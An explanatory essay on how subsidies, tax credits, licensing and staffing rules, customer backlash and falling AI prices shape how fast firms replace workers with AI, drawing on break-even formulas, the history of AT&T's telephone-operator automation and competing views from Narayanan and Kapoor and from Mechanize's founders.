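# How subsidies, licensing rules and local opposition affect the pace at which AI replaces workers

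## How a firm decides to replace a worker, and what can slow it

Labour substitution is the use of a machine or an artificial intelligence (AI) system to do work that an employer used to pay a person to do. For two centuries, employers mostly did this with machinery in fields and factories. AI has extended it to office work such as writing, programming, bookkeeping and customer service. Tax codes, subsidy agreements, licensing laws, union contracts, town councils and customers all affect whether replacing a worker is profitable, and sometimes whether it is legal.

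The word *friction* covers any tax, rule, contract, protest or expected loss of goodwill that makes replacing a worker more expensive, slower or unlawful. People disagree about how much frictions matter, partly because they lump different outcomes together. A friction may prevent a replacement permanently or only postpone it. It may also cause *redirection*, a change in where automation happens or which tasks it covers, rather than in how much of it happens. Suppose a state taxes warehouse robots and a retailer responds by building its automated warehouse across the border. The state's job figures will make the tax look successful, even though the retailer has still automated the work. Economists use the term *leakage* for this movement of automated production to places without the friction.

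Deployment, the use of AI in the economy, is also distinct from development, the building of more capable AI. Most frictions act on deployment. A law that requires a human pharmacist behind the counter, for example, does not directly slow a laboratory training its next model. Slower deployment might still leave extra time or human oversight for reducing the risks of AI (safety slack), but that depends a good deal on what developers do in the meantime. In the McKinsey Global Institute report *Workforce in motion*, Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026) similarly define the adoption of automation as its deployment in real work, which determines how much of its technical potential is realised. They estimate that about 11 million American workers in declining occupations may need to move to new jobs, with a range of six million to 16 million depending on the pace of adoption and its effect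 on the demand for labour.

### Jobs as bundles of tasks

Most economists who study automation treat a job as a bundle of tasks, because machines tend to take over tasks one at a time. *AI-Driven Transformation of Platform Work* (Latif, 2026) shows how much the tasks in one job can differ in their potential for automation. Latif broke four kinds of online freelance work into tasks and scored each task on five traits: how easily it separates from other work, how much it depends on context, how much social interaction it involves, how much good data exists for it, and how complex its decisions are. An AI model produced the first scores, and Latif corrected them against fieldwork. On the resulting scale of automation potential, from 0 to 1, a freelance writer's proofreading scores 0.91, research 0.57, drafting 0.29 and consulting with clients 0.02.

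These scores are projections from 2024 and early 2025, and the low one for drafting already looks doubtful given what AI systems could write by late 2026. The spread is more informative than any single score, because it means that whether AI can replace a writer depends on the task. Jobs can also disappear without AI ever doing a whole one. Latif gives proofreading a weight of 12% in a freelance writer's work. If proofreading also took 12% of the hours, a publisher with ten such writers could automate that task alone and manage with nine.

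### The break-even comparison

A firm automates a task when the full cost of using a machine is lower than the full cost of employing a worker to do it. The worker's cost includes the wage, payroll tax and benefits. The machine's cost includes the purchase price or subscription, the work of fitting it into existing systems, the time people spend supervising it, and the losses from its mistakes.

*AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) puts most of this into a short formula. Take a task that occupies a person for one hour at an hourly cost of *w*. The AI method needs *k* units of computing for an acceptable result, counting failed attempts. Each unit costs *p*, and a more efficient system (a higher γ) needs fewer of them. Someone must also spend *v* hours reviewing and correcting the output. The firm gives the task to AI when

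*pk*/γ + *wv* ≤ *w*, or equivalently when *k* ≤ γ(1 − *v*)*w*/*p*.

If a task takes an hour for a worker who costs $30 an hour, and reviewing the AI's output takes 15 minutes, the review costs $7.50, so the firm will spend up to $22.50 on computing. If review takes as long as doing the work, automation saves no money even when computing is free. When automation saves money on a share *a* of the tasks, and review takes a fraction *v* of the time the work took, each unit of output still needs 1 − (1 − *v*)*a* of the original hours. Automating 60% of these hour-long tasks, with 15 minutes of review for each, therefore leaves people working 55% of the original hours.

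The formula assumes that the firm already has the AI tools in place. If the firm must first pay to integrate them, the future savings, discounted to present value, must also cover that cost. This can delay a replacement even when the AI's monthly cost is low.

*Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) distinguishes full automation, in which the system performs at the level the task requires, from partial automation, in which a less accurate system works alongside people. Accuracy is expensive to develop, so the cheapest option may well be a mediocre system with a person making up the difference. In the model in *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026), moving work from a person to a technically capable AI system pays only if the system is cheaper after an adjustment for risk. If an AI system has a one in ten chance each year of a blunder that costs $100,000, and a careful employee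 has a one in twenty chance of the same blunder, the adjustment adds $5,000 a year to the AI system's cost relative to the employee's.

### What low wages do to the sums

A firm gains less from replacing a cheaper worker with a machine. In the formula above, lowering the worker's hourly cost from $30 to $5 reduces the amount left for computing from $22.50 to $3.75. An AI method that uses $10 of computing for each task would displace the $30 worker but not the $5 worker.

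Latif uses this reasoning to help explain why online freelancers in Nairobi were, on the whole, only moderately worried about losing work to AI, even though the study's task model projected heavy disruption. The study surveyed 52 freelancers and interviewed 20 of them between January and July 2024. Latif offers several explanations, including their long practice in coping with unstable work, but also argues that where labour is cheap, the gains from automation often fail to justify its upfront costs and its errors. One customer support agent, whom Latif calls Sierra, worked remotely for an American firm that automated its replies to customers. The firm moved her to the back office, where she carried out the changes customers had asked for. She also complained that remote workers, unlike her American colleagues, received no medical benefits, which reduces the firm's cost of keeping her.

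The study did not compare adoption at different wage levels, so the low-wage explanation is Latif's interpretation. Some of the study's evidence suggests a delay more than lasting protection. Latif cites an estimate that the supply of jobs on one large freelance platform fell by 24% after the release of ChatGPT. Another interviewee, Theo, said in March 2024 that clients who had tried AI for writing still needed people to fix its quality problems. By the end of September he was struggling to find web development work. Whether wages in Nairobi are low enough to protect a job also depends on the price of AI, which has fallen a great deal since 2024, so the comparison could easily come out differently now.

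### A worked example with frictions

An American employee who earns $60,000 a year costs the employer $64,590 with the 7.65% payroll tax, leaving benefits aside. If an AI system that does the same work costs $55,000 a year with everything included, the firm saves $9,590 a year by replacing the employee, and it will do so if there is no friction.

If the state offers a $5,000 tax credit for each job the firm keeps, replacing the employee forfeits the credit and in effect raises the cost of the AI option to $60,000. That is still $4,590 less than keeping the employee, so the firm still replaces the employee. The result is the same if there is no credit but some customers resent the change and leave, costing the firm $5,000 a year in lost profit. If the firm would lose both the credit and the customers, the AI option costs $65,000, and keeping the employee is cheaper by $410.

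The tax credit and the customers save the job only in combination, so a study of either one alone would conclude that it had no effect. The margin is so small that a 1% fall in the price of the AI system would wipe it out. So would $1,000 of health insurance, because benefits count towards the cost of the worker. A one-off integration bill would discourage replacement. At a saving of $9,590 a year, a firm that spent $30,000 on installing the system would need more than three years to recover the money, and might prefer to wait for a better system.

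The frictions enter the comparison at different points:

| Friction | What it is | Where it enters |
|---|---|---|
| Token tax | A charge on the use of AI models, levied on the units of text they process or on the revenue from them | Raises the running cost of the AI system |
| Employment-conditioned subsidy | A grant or tax break that a firm keeps only if it creates or retains a stated number of jobs or amount of payroll | Adds the forfeited money to the cost of replacing workers |
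| Clawback | A clause that makes a firm repay a subsidy when it misses its promises | Adds money the firm has already received, possibly several years' worth |
| Lost custom | Customers who leave, or whom the firm expects to leave | Adds the lost profit to the cost of replacing workers |
| Licensing rule | A law that reserves a task for people who hold a licence | Takes the AI system out of the comparison for that task |
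| Staffing rule | A law or contract that requires a human presence or a minimum crew, whatever the machine can do | Takes away the option of operating without the worker |

Some tax rules instead encourage firms to replace workers. Payroll tax makes workers more expensive, while bonus depreciation makes equipment and software cheaper by letting a firm deduct the cost at once rather than over several years. A government can easily end up paying firms to keep jobs through one programme while its tax code rewards them for cutting the same jobs.

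A licensing rule bars a firm from using an AI system in place of the licence holder, whatever the system costs. A staffing rule lets the firm buy the system but requires it to keep paying the employee, so its bill in the example rises from $64,590 to $119,590. The firm would accept that only if the system improved the work in some other way. Licensing and staffing rules therefore hold up much better against a fall in AI prices than a $410 margin does. But a rule covers only particular tasks, and a firm can automate everything around them, so that one licence holder signs off work that used to occupy five. Legislators can also repeal a rule, or a higher level of government can bar a lower one from making it (pre-emption).

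### How far replacement had gone by December 2026

No official statistic counts the workers whom AI has replaced. Two American figures often stand in for one.

The better-known count comes from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps dismissed employees find new work and publishes a monthly tally of announced job cuts. Employers cited AI for 142,393 cuts between January and November 2026, up from 54,694 in the same months of 2025 (Giella, 2026, *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*). Total job cuts fell 41% over the same period, from 1,170,821 to 692,510 (Blumenfeld, 2026, *Challenger Report*), so AI's share rose from under 5% to 21%. The number of AI cuts varied widely from month to month, with 38,579 in May alone (CME Group, 2026).

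The tally records announced cuts, and the jobs involved may last for years after the announcement. In November, Procter & Gamble said that it planned to shrink its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030. The tally also relies on the reason the employer gives, which may not be the real one. Some cuts that involve AI may be counted under other reasons. In the first eleven months of 2025, Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report* (2025) attributed 128,255 cuts to restructuring, more than twice the number attributed to AI, and a reorganisation around new software could plausibly be counted as either. The tally doesn't count vacancies that a firm decides not to fill.

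The other figure, on unfilled vacancies, comes from *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*, which the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group, published with a partner organisation, RAISE US, in November 2026. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) summarises its main estimate that the United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than the roughly 33.4 million it would have if growth had stayed on its 2005 to 2019 path. The gap is roughly ten times the number of AI job cuts that employers announced in 2026. The researchers attribute it to people whom firms never hired, not to layoffs.

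The size of such a gap depends on the past trend it is measured against. Earlier in 2026, *Three Million Missing Jobs*, by the institute's chief economist, Levanon, estimated a gap twice as large for finance, information, and professional and business services. According to the November report, higher interest rates and the unwinding of pandemic-era hiring may explain part of the shortfall. Levanon is less inclined to blame the pandemic, because employment in these sectors had essentially returned to its old trend by late 2022 and only then began to drift away from it. But the timing also counts against AI as the main cause. Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026) dates the peak in white-collar employment to November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT, and few firms can have reorganised around it that quickly. AI may well have deepened a decline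 that began for other reasons.

The November report's most suggestive finding is that in industries that use AI widely, the share of job postings at entry level was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average in the year to June 2026, while across the broader economy it hardly moved. This is a correlation and does not show that AI is doing work junior employees would have done. But if firms are replacing workers mainly by not hiring them, several frictions will not apply to much of the replacement. A firm that leaves a post empty issues no layoff notice and is unlikely to make the news, though it may still fall short of the headcount required by a subsidy contract.

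## The case that institutions will set the pace

Some economists and computer scientists think the break-even comparison, which treats replacing a worker as an ordinary purchase, leaves out most of what takes time. A firm may have to reorganise its work before the machine is useful, customers and regulators have to accept the change, and people who stand to lose from it may try to stop it. On this view, organisations, laws and habits largely determine when firms automate the work that AI is capable of doing.

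### Four stages from laboratory to workplace

The best-known recent version of the argument is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor. They class AI as a "normal" technology, like electricity and the internet, and expect it to transform the economy, but over decades. They divide this process into four stages, and Narayanan's slides for a World Bank talk list obstacles at each one.

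| Stage | What happens | Example | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Researchers develop methods that improve what AI can do | Large language models | Researchers crowd into the same few approaches |
| Innovation | Companies turn the methods into products | A code editor with AI built in | A system that can do a task may not do it reliably |
| Adoption | People and firms decide to use the products | Someone builds a simple app with AI | Users need time to learn, and some uses are unsafe |
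| Diffusion | Organisations and governments change their structures, laws and norms to suit the technology | Factory owners reorganise production around electric motors | Reorganising a firm or changing a law is slow |

The later stages can also hold back the earlier ones. *Lab vs. Life*, an essay on the argument, contrasts self-driving cars with AlphaZero, a program that became better at chess than any human after only three hours of playing against itself. Developers of self-driving cars had to learn from trials on real roads, which took over two decades. Narayanan and Kapoor think much valuable work is closer to driving than to chess, partly because organisations never write down a lot of what their staff know.

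Because most of these obstacles lie outside the AI system, a better model does not remove them. Narayanan and Kapoor's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) gives the example of air traffic control, which still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology even though the drawbacks of not modernising it are plain. It also warns against confusing access with use. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but they used it for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. That figure is too old to be much of a guide to use in late 2026, but the distinction still matters because a firm can buy every employee an AI subscription in an afternoon without changing how many employees it needs.

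Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) restated the argument in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, after another nineteen months of progress. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but still think that human and organisational change will limit the pace of transformation more than capability does. They disagree with people who expect a superintelligent AI to remove such obstacles, and also with people who treat existing professions and procedures as fixed and try to make technology fit them. In medicine, for instance, AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. Kapoor and colleagues want to find out whether trials can be made faster.

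The forecast of slow change is less secure than the history behind it might suggest. If institutions set the pace, reforming them speeds up change, and some of the people who predict slow change are working on those reforms.

### Who has the power to block a machine

The delays that Narayanan and Kapoor describe need not be intentional, but economic historians have also studied people who delayed machines on purpose. Joel Mokyr, who shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics, argues in *The Gifts of Athena* that a new technique has to survive politics as well as the market. People whose skills or equipment are tied to the old technique may lose even if society gains overall. If they cannot compete in the market, they can turn to guild rules, legislation or violence. Mokyr thinks competition between states weakened this resistance in Europe, because a ruler who kept out a useful machine risked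 falling behind a neighbour who allowed it.

In *The Technology Trap* (2019), Carl Benedikt Frey applies similar reasoning to the replacement of workers. He separates technologies that make workers more productive from technologies that replace them, and expects serious resistance mainly to the second kind. Before the Industrial Revolution, rulers often sided with the workers, because unemployed craftsmen might riot and rulers gained little from the machines. Frey retells the story of Elizabeth I refusing William Lee a patent on his knitting machine in 1589 because it might put hand knitters out of work.

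By the early nineteenth century, the British government had stopped siding with workers who opposed machinery. Manufacturers and merchants had gained political influence, and ministers worried about losing trade to foreign rivals. When the Luddites broke textile machinery, the government sent troops against them. Workers had as much reason to object as before, but they no longer had the power to stop the machines. Frey concludes that technologies that replace workers spread when the people who lose from them cannot block them.

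This theory gives some reason to expect a slower transition now, because office workers can vote and many belong to organised professions. But it is easy to make the theory fit any past outcome by judging how much power a machine's opponents had from whether the machine spread. To make a real prediction, one has to say in advance who has the power to block what. Graduates whom firms never hire probably lack that power, since they have no workplace to organise and may not know that AI was a reason they weren't hired.

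### Ninety years to replace the telephone operator

Early telephone operators connected each call by plugging a wire into a switchboard. In 1889, Almon Strowger invented a mechanical switch that could do this. AT&T, the company that dominated American telephone service, installed its first dial telephones in Norfolk, Virginia, in November 1919. It replaced its last local operators, on Santa Catalina Island in California, in June 1978.

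*Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021) uses company records and local data to examine why AT&T took so long to automate. The company should have been well placed to do so, because it was huge, could raise capital, knew the technology well and made its own equipment.

Limits in the technology, rather than slow institutions, caused part of the delay in the first thirty years after 1889. AT&T tested automatic switches in the early 1900s and found that they gave neither better service nor any material savings. Mechanical switching did not match operators on speed and errors until the late 1910s. In 1917 the company began recommending it for large cities, where its engineers expected it to reduce the need for operators by 70% to 80%.

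The machine also had to fit a business that had grown up around operators. Besides connecting calls, operators looked up numbers, helped confused callers, timed calls and wrote the tickets from which AT&T prepared its bills. AT&T had to find another way to do each of these tasks. Telephone numbers were a problem too, because callers in large cities asked for an exchange by name and then gave four digits, and they could not enter a name on a dial that had only numbers. AT&T eventually added letters to the dial so callers could enter the first part of the exchange's name.

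Customers needed new telephones, new directories and lessons in dialling. AT&T taught them to dial through newspapers, radio, cinema previews and in-person demonstrations. Some customers resented having to do the operator's work. Local managers doubted that the equipment would be reliable or save money. Preparing an exchange typically took two to three years, although the final switch from operators to machines took only a few minutes.

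Feigenbaum and Gross describe connecting calls as an "integral" task, one that interacts with nearly everything else the firm does. They contrast it with laundry, where a washing machine could replace hand washing without much other change. The usual description of a job as a bundle of tasks tends to leave out these interactions. Two tasks may be equally easy for a machine and take the same number of hours, yet one may be far more expensive to automate because many other tasks depend on it.

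By 1919 AT&T had solved many of these problems, but it needed another 59 years to finish. The main reason was the size of the exchanges. A network with *N* subscribers has *N*(*N* − 1)/2 possible connections, so a town with 500 subscribers has 124,750 and a city with 45,000 has just over a billion. In a big city, operators had to learn more switchboard positions and pass calls through more hands, so the work grew faster than the number of customers. Mechanical switching saved money mostly by containing this growth, so it saved little in small towns, where a few operators could handle the calls.

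AT&T therefore automated the cities first and waited for the equipment to improve or the towns to grow. About 32% of its telephones had dial service by 1930 and 60% by 1940. The Depression slowed installation and wartime limits on copper stopped it, but Feigenbaum and Gross think these interruptions were too short to explain such a long delay.

Law and public opinion slowed automation at AT&T less than obstacles inside the firm, which had built its systems around operators and ran thousands of exchanges where the machine did not pay for itself. AT&T needed regulators' approval to change its prices. Newspapers reported the job losses that came with each installation, and Congress eventually held hearings at which AT&T's executives faced the operators' union representatives. But regulation may even have encouraged automation, because AT&T could use its spending on equipment to justify higher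 prices.

AT&T was also a regulated monopoly from 1913. Feigenbaum and Gross argue that this should have helped it automate, since its size made large investments easier. But a monopoly can often wait longer than a firm with rivals. Ninety years is probably a poor estimate of how long automation would take in an industry where a competitor can automate first and undercut everyone else.

### What happened to the operators

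Dial service spread slowly across the country, but the transition was abrupt for operators in the cities that adopted it. *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) compared cities that switched before 1940 with cities that did not. After a city switched, the number of women aged 16 to 25 who worked there as operators immediately fell by 50% to 80%.

Feigenbaum and Gross used family trees that genealogists had put online to follow the women who already had these jobs through the census, even when they married and changed their names. They traced 16,253 operators from 1920 to 1930 and another 11,220 from 1930 to 1940, and compared them with similar working women in the same neighbourhoods. Ten years later, operators from cities that had automated were less likely to be working than the comparison groups would suggest, and those who did work were more likely to be in lower-paying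 occupations. Older operators were especially likely to have left the workforce.

Women who reached working age later did better. Their employment rate did not fall, because other employers took on more typists, secretaries and food service workers. Feigenbaum and Gross found no evidence of significantly lower wages either, though wage data for the period are limited. The recovery was weaker in manufacturing cities and places the Depression had hit hard, so it depended on demand from other employers.

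Someone looking only at national totals could have concluded that mechanical switching was not replacing anyone. The 1920 census implies about 140,000 operators in the telephone industry, and by 1930 there were nearly 190,000. Demand for calls grew so quickly that the number of operators rose by about a third in the same decade that AT&T moved almost a third of its telephones to dial.

### What to expect if the view is right

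Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that the world in 2027 would look pretty much like 2025. They also expect a growing share of human work to consist of directing and supervising AI systems. Narayanan cites radiology as one example of a job that outlasted predictions of its end. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training radiologists, yet forecasters project that the occupation will grow for decades.

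The telephone case suggests that firms will automate self-contained tasks, such as proofreading, well before tasks that many other tasks depend on. It also suggests that new firms will move faster than old ones, because they have fewer systems to rebuild. A better model should not cause a sudden rise in replacement across the economy, since it does little to speed up the reorganisation that has to follow.

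Impressive results in mathematics or on benchmarks do not count against this view, and neither does a large number of users. Narayanan and Kapoor say themselves that a new breakthrough should not make anyone more sceptical of it. They also call its core "almost tautological", and a claim that survives every advance in capability may predict nothing. The timescale of decades is much easier to test. It would look wrong if large, established firms began replacing people in integral roles within a year or two of AI becoming capable of the work, or if replacement rose soon after major model releases in many industries at once, despite their different laws and ways of working.

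Some early evidence counts against the forecast of a slow transition. The job cuts that American employers attributed to AI in the first eleven months of 2026 equaled less than half a percent of the country's white-collar jobs, which fits the forecast, but they were 2.6 times the number for the same months of 2025. Three more years of growth at that rate would bring the cuts to about 2.5 million, or nearly 8% of those white-collar jobs, in the first eleven months of 2029 alone. Two years of data are far too few to establish a trend, but if growth like that continued for long, the forecast would be wrong.

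A slow start would not show that AI is like earlier technologies. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply published on the forum LessWrong, accepts that the effects may arrive gradually at first, but denies that this makes AI continuous with those technologies. *Lab vs. Life* suggests a possible difference. AT&T had to rebuild its business around automatic telephone switching, whereas a sufficiently flexible AI system might adapt itself to the existing business, which would remove much of the cost of reorganising.

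Narayanan and Kapoor concede that their view is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems automate AI research. In 2025 they gave this possibility little attention because they thought outside bottlenecks would remain. Kapoor and colleagues now plan to test for it regularly. In their first trials, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that AI agents wrote on open-ended questions. If later agents pass these tests, the invention stage could become much faster, and it would become clearer how much of the delay comes from the other three stages.

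## The case that cost and competition will overrun resistance

AT&T could take decades to replace its operators partly because no rival was undercutting it. Some economists and AI developers think employers will have less time with AI. They expect the savings to become so large, and competitors and foreign governments to pursue them so quickly, that taxes, rules and protests will do little to slow automation.

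The founders of Mechanize, a start-up that makes training environments for AI systems, hold an especially uncompromising version of this view. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue in *The future of AI is already written* that AI will eventually do virtually every human job, whatever anyone decides now.

### How one replacement leads to the next

The employee in the earlier example costs $64,590 a year. If the price of the AI alternative halves from $55,000 to $27,500, the first firm to switch saves $37,090 a year on each such post. It can pass half of that on to customers in lower prices and keep the rest. A rival that kept its staff for fear of losing customers then loses customers anyway, because it charges more.

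New firms add to the pressure. Because they never hired workers for the jobs AI now does, they avoid the layoffs, union bargaining and subsidy repayments that an established firm may face. They also have no old systems to rebuild, so the slowness of established firms protects workers there only while customers have no alternative. Licensing rules, however, bind new firms as much as old ones.

Governments compete too. A state that taxes AI heavily may lose the industry to a neighbour, and Barnett and colleagues think that any nation that declines to adopt AI will quickly fall far behind the rest. Mokyr gives a similar explanation for why European rulers stopped protecting craftsmen from machines.

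The argument that cost and competition will overcome resistance is plausible for a software company or a call centre. It is weaker for a public hospital or a tax office, which no competitor can easily put out of business.

### Why Mechanize's founders call it inevitable

Barnett and colleagues compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley. People can put barriers in its way, but these "only delay the inevitable". Their main evidence is that inventors often reach the same result independently. Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult discovered the same process for smelting aluminium in 1886, on opposite sides of the Atlantic. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for the telephone on the same day in 1876.

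Such coincidences suggest that a technology will usually be invented even if one inventor holds back, but they are much weaker evidence about how soon employers will use it to replace people. AT&T still had local operators to replace 102 years after the telephone was invented.

One objection is that the United States nearly ended nuclear power. Barnett and colleagues reply that nuclear power was easy to restrain because coal, gas and hydroelectricity do the same job at a similar cost. They think nuclear weapons are a better comparison for AI, because nothing else matches them and countries built them despite international efforts to control them. But an employer deciding whether to buy AI already has a substitute in the person doing the job. When AI saves 15% of the cost of employing that person, as in the original example, the choice is more like the one between nuclear power and coal. The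 comparison with weapons fits better once AI is far cheaper than people or does work they cannot do.

Barnett and colleagues also accept that governments may be able to delay or regulate the use of a technology, and they give no dates, so their essay is compatible with a transition that takes decades. Mechanize's *How to fully automate software engineering* predicts that AI will soon write the vast majority of code. It does not predict that most engineering jobs will vanish at once, since compilers already generate nearly all machine code and programmers still have work. Mechanize has a commercial interest in full automation, and the essay on inevitability ends with an invitation to apply for a job there.

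### Regulation as a brake on growth

Two of the founders, Erdil and Besiroglu, made a more careful argument before they started the company, in *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023). They examined whether AI could produce "explosive" growth, which they define as world output rising more than 30% above its previous peak within a year. Regulation was one of nine objections they considered.

Erdil and Besiroglu write that governments could slow AI down by restricting large training runs, prohibiting AI in certain activities (such as hospital work without human supervision), or using intellectual property law to keep data from developers. They take these possibilities seriously, partly because training advanced AI requires a lot of computing hardware, which is hard to hide.

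They doubt the restrictions would last. The economic value of AI would give governments and firms a strong reason to remove or evade them, and military rivalry would make international agreement difficult. Better algorithms and cheaper hardware would also reduce the resources needed for training, so a government would have to watch more and more people to enforce a limit. Britain had a similar problem when it banned the emigration of skilled workers and the export of industrial machinery. Smugglers took workers, machines and blueprints out of the country from the 1780s until Britain repealed the bans in the 1840s.

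Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that regulation is "unlikely" to block explosive growth, by which they mean a probability of 10% to 33%. That is not negligible, and they also concede that regulation may delay AI's economic effects.

Their conclusion about growth does not apply directly to jobs. In one of their simplified models, a tenth of all tasks cannot be automated cheaply, yet output still rises 100-fold because the resources once used for the other tasks move to that tenth. If many of those resources are workers, regulation could fail to stop explosive growth and still keep a lot of people employed.

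### How much time a tax buys

Falling prices weaken a tax on AI, and a little algebra shows by how much. Suppose that AI for a given job costs *P* today and that its price falls at a steady rate *g*, so that after *t* years it costs *Pe*^(−*gt*). The firm replaces the worker once the price falls to *W*, the most it is willing to pay. Without a tax, this takes ln(*P*/*W*)/*g* years. A tax at rate τ multiplies the price by 1 + τ, so the wait becomes ln((1 + τ)*P*/*W*)/*g*. Subtracting one from the other gives

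delay = ln(1 + τ)/*g*.

Today's price and the worker's wage cancel out, leaving only the tax rate and *g*, the annual decline in the log of the price. If the price falls 10% a year, *g* is −ln 0.9, or about 0.105. If it falls 13-fold a year, *g* is ln 13, or about 2.56.

The 13-fold figure comes from the research group Epoch AI. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) summarises the group's work on the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

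If the price of AI falls 13-fold each year, a tax that doubles the price would delay AI's fall to any given price by about 3.2 months. The same tax on a machine whose price falls 10% a year would cause a delay of about 6.6 years. To delay AI by three years, a tax would have to multiply its price by 13 × 13 × 13, or about 2,200. If this is the right price to use, no tax that a legislature is likely to pass would delay the replacement of workers for long.

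### Which price is falling

Besiroglu co-founded Epoch AI in 2022 and left it to lead Mechanize (Dyos, 2025, *A tech founder is getting skewered online*). But researchers elsewhere have also found steep price declines. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, estimate that the price of a given level of benchmark performance fell five- to tenfold a year between April 2024 and November 2025. At that rate, a tax that doubled the price would cause a delay of 3.6 to 5.2 months.

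In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) estimates a slower decline in AI prices, using the posted prices of 3,208 models from 86 providers. Adjusted for model quality, prices fell by 0.73 log points a year, or roughly half. When Zhu followed the same models over time, as statistical agencies do with software, prices fell by only 0.10 log points, or about 10%. The price of a completed task stopped falling because newer "reasoning" models use many more tokens, the units of text for which AI companies charge, to work through a problem.

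The choice of price makes an enormous difference to the delay:

| Price | Annual fall | Delay from a 10% tax | Delay from a tax that doubles the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed benchmark score (Roodman and Bye) | 13-fold | 2 weeks | 3.2 months |
| The same, two years after AI first reaches the score (Roodman and Bye) | 4.7-fold | 3 weeks | 5.4 months |
| AI services, adjusted for quality (Zhu) | About half | 7 weeks | 11 months |
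| The same model over time (Zhu) | About 10% | 11 months | 6.9 years |
| Completed task (Zhu) | None | Indefinite | Indefinite |

Employers care most about the last row because they pay for finished work. AI can still get cheaper for a particular job, though. Even after counting the extra tokens, Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of a fixed level of performance fell steeply. They also found that the cost of running the most advanced models *rose* between three- and 18-fold a year. A publisher that needs only proofreading can stay with a model that is good enough and pay much less for it over time, but a firm whose work always needs the newest model may see no saving.

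Some businesses seem to be settling for less advanced AI models. Fortune (2026) reported data from Ramp, a company that manages corporate spending, showing that the price American businesses paid for a million tokens fell from a peak of $1.15 in March to 68 cents by September. Over about a month, the share of use going to the most advanced models also dropped from 53% to 45%.

Doing well on a benchmark is still far from doing a job, and Roodman and Bye acknowledge that benchmarks are an imperfect proxy for what AI costs in the market. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the group tried six models on real tasks from its own work in November 2026, and none met its standard for an employee. The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead the group's index of capabilities. Until a model can do the work, an employer cannot use its price per question to judge when replacing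 workers will save money.

Employers also have to pay for integration, supervision and mistakes, and these costs may not fall with the price of computing. They don't change how long a tax on tokens delays replacement, as long as replacing the worker can still save money. They have a large effect on the delay from frictions that cost a fixed number of dollars. In the earlier example, a tax credit and the threat of lost customers together made keeping the employee $410 a year cheaper than using the AI system. If $15,000 of the system's $55,000 cost is computing, a 13-fold annual fall in computing prices eliminates that difference in about four days. If only $400 is computing, the system would still cost $10 more than the employee even if computing were free, and the job is safe until another cost falls.

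### What changes if AI can do all office work

Those other costs might fall quickly as well if AI systems can do the office work of fitting themselves into a firm. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, thinks such systems may be close. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. They also think AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027. Their most important evidence is an estimate by METR, which evaluates AI systems, that progress at Anthropic is about twice as fast as it has been historically, mostly because of AI.

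The group has both overestimated and underestimated the pace of AI progress. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later revised to 75%. But less than three months before the November update, even in the group's most aggressive model, the acceleration that the group now infers from METR's figures had less than a 4% chance of happening. Forecasts that change this much in a few months are an unreliable basis for a date, though they are a good reason not to rule out an early one.

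These are also forecasts of what AI will be able to do, and a firm may still lack permission to use it or a customer willing to accept it. The group believes people can still influence events. Its 2027 forecast assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, but Lifland and colleagues call for one.

### Rules that price cannot beat

The delay formula does not apply to a licensing rule, because a lower price does not make a prohibited machine legal. Erdil and Besiroglu's doubts about enforcement are also less persuasive for licensing rules. Limits on AI training may need worldwide surveillance, because a developer could move or hide the work, but an inspector can check whether a hospital has a radiologist by visiting it. Britain's export ban is also a poor guide to such rules, since it tried to keep machines from foreigners and did not stop British manufacturers from using them.

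Cheaper AI can still weaken a prohibition through politics. When the AI system costs $55,000, a rule that keeps the $64,590 employee in place costs the employer $9,590 a year. When the system costs $5,000, the rule costs $59,590, so the employer has over six times as much to gain from lobbying for repeal or finding a way around it, while the employee has the same salary to defend. It is much harder to estimate how quickly legislators give way to such pressure than to estimate the price of a token. Erdil and Besiroglu themselves list as an open question whether regulation delays more valuable technologies for less time.

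## The case for slowing replacement on purpose, and the case against

The simplest way for a government to try to slow the transition is to tax the machines that replace workers. Economists disagree about whether it should. Supporters think firms automate too much, or too quickly, because they ignore costs that fall on other people. Opponents think a tax on machines would lower living standards, including those of the workers it is meant to protect.

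### Machines that barely pay for themselves

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo use the term "so-so" automation for technology that displaces workers without making production much more efficient. Automation reduces the demand for labour by taking over tasks. It can also increase that demand, because firms with lower costs can cut prices, sell more and hire people for the tasks machines cannot do. With so-so automation, costs hardly fall, so the second effect is too weak to offset the first. Watson, in *Increasing the Tax Burden on Capital Investment and Automation Hurts Workers*, gives the example of supermarket self-checkout, which reduces the need for cashiers only because customers scan their own shopping, though he rejects the case for taxing it.

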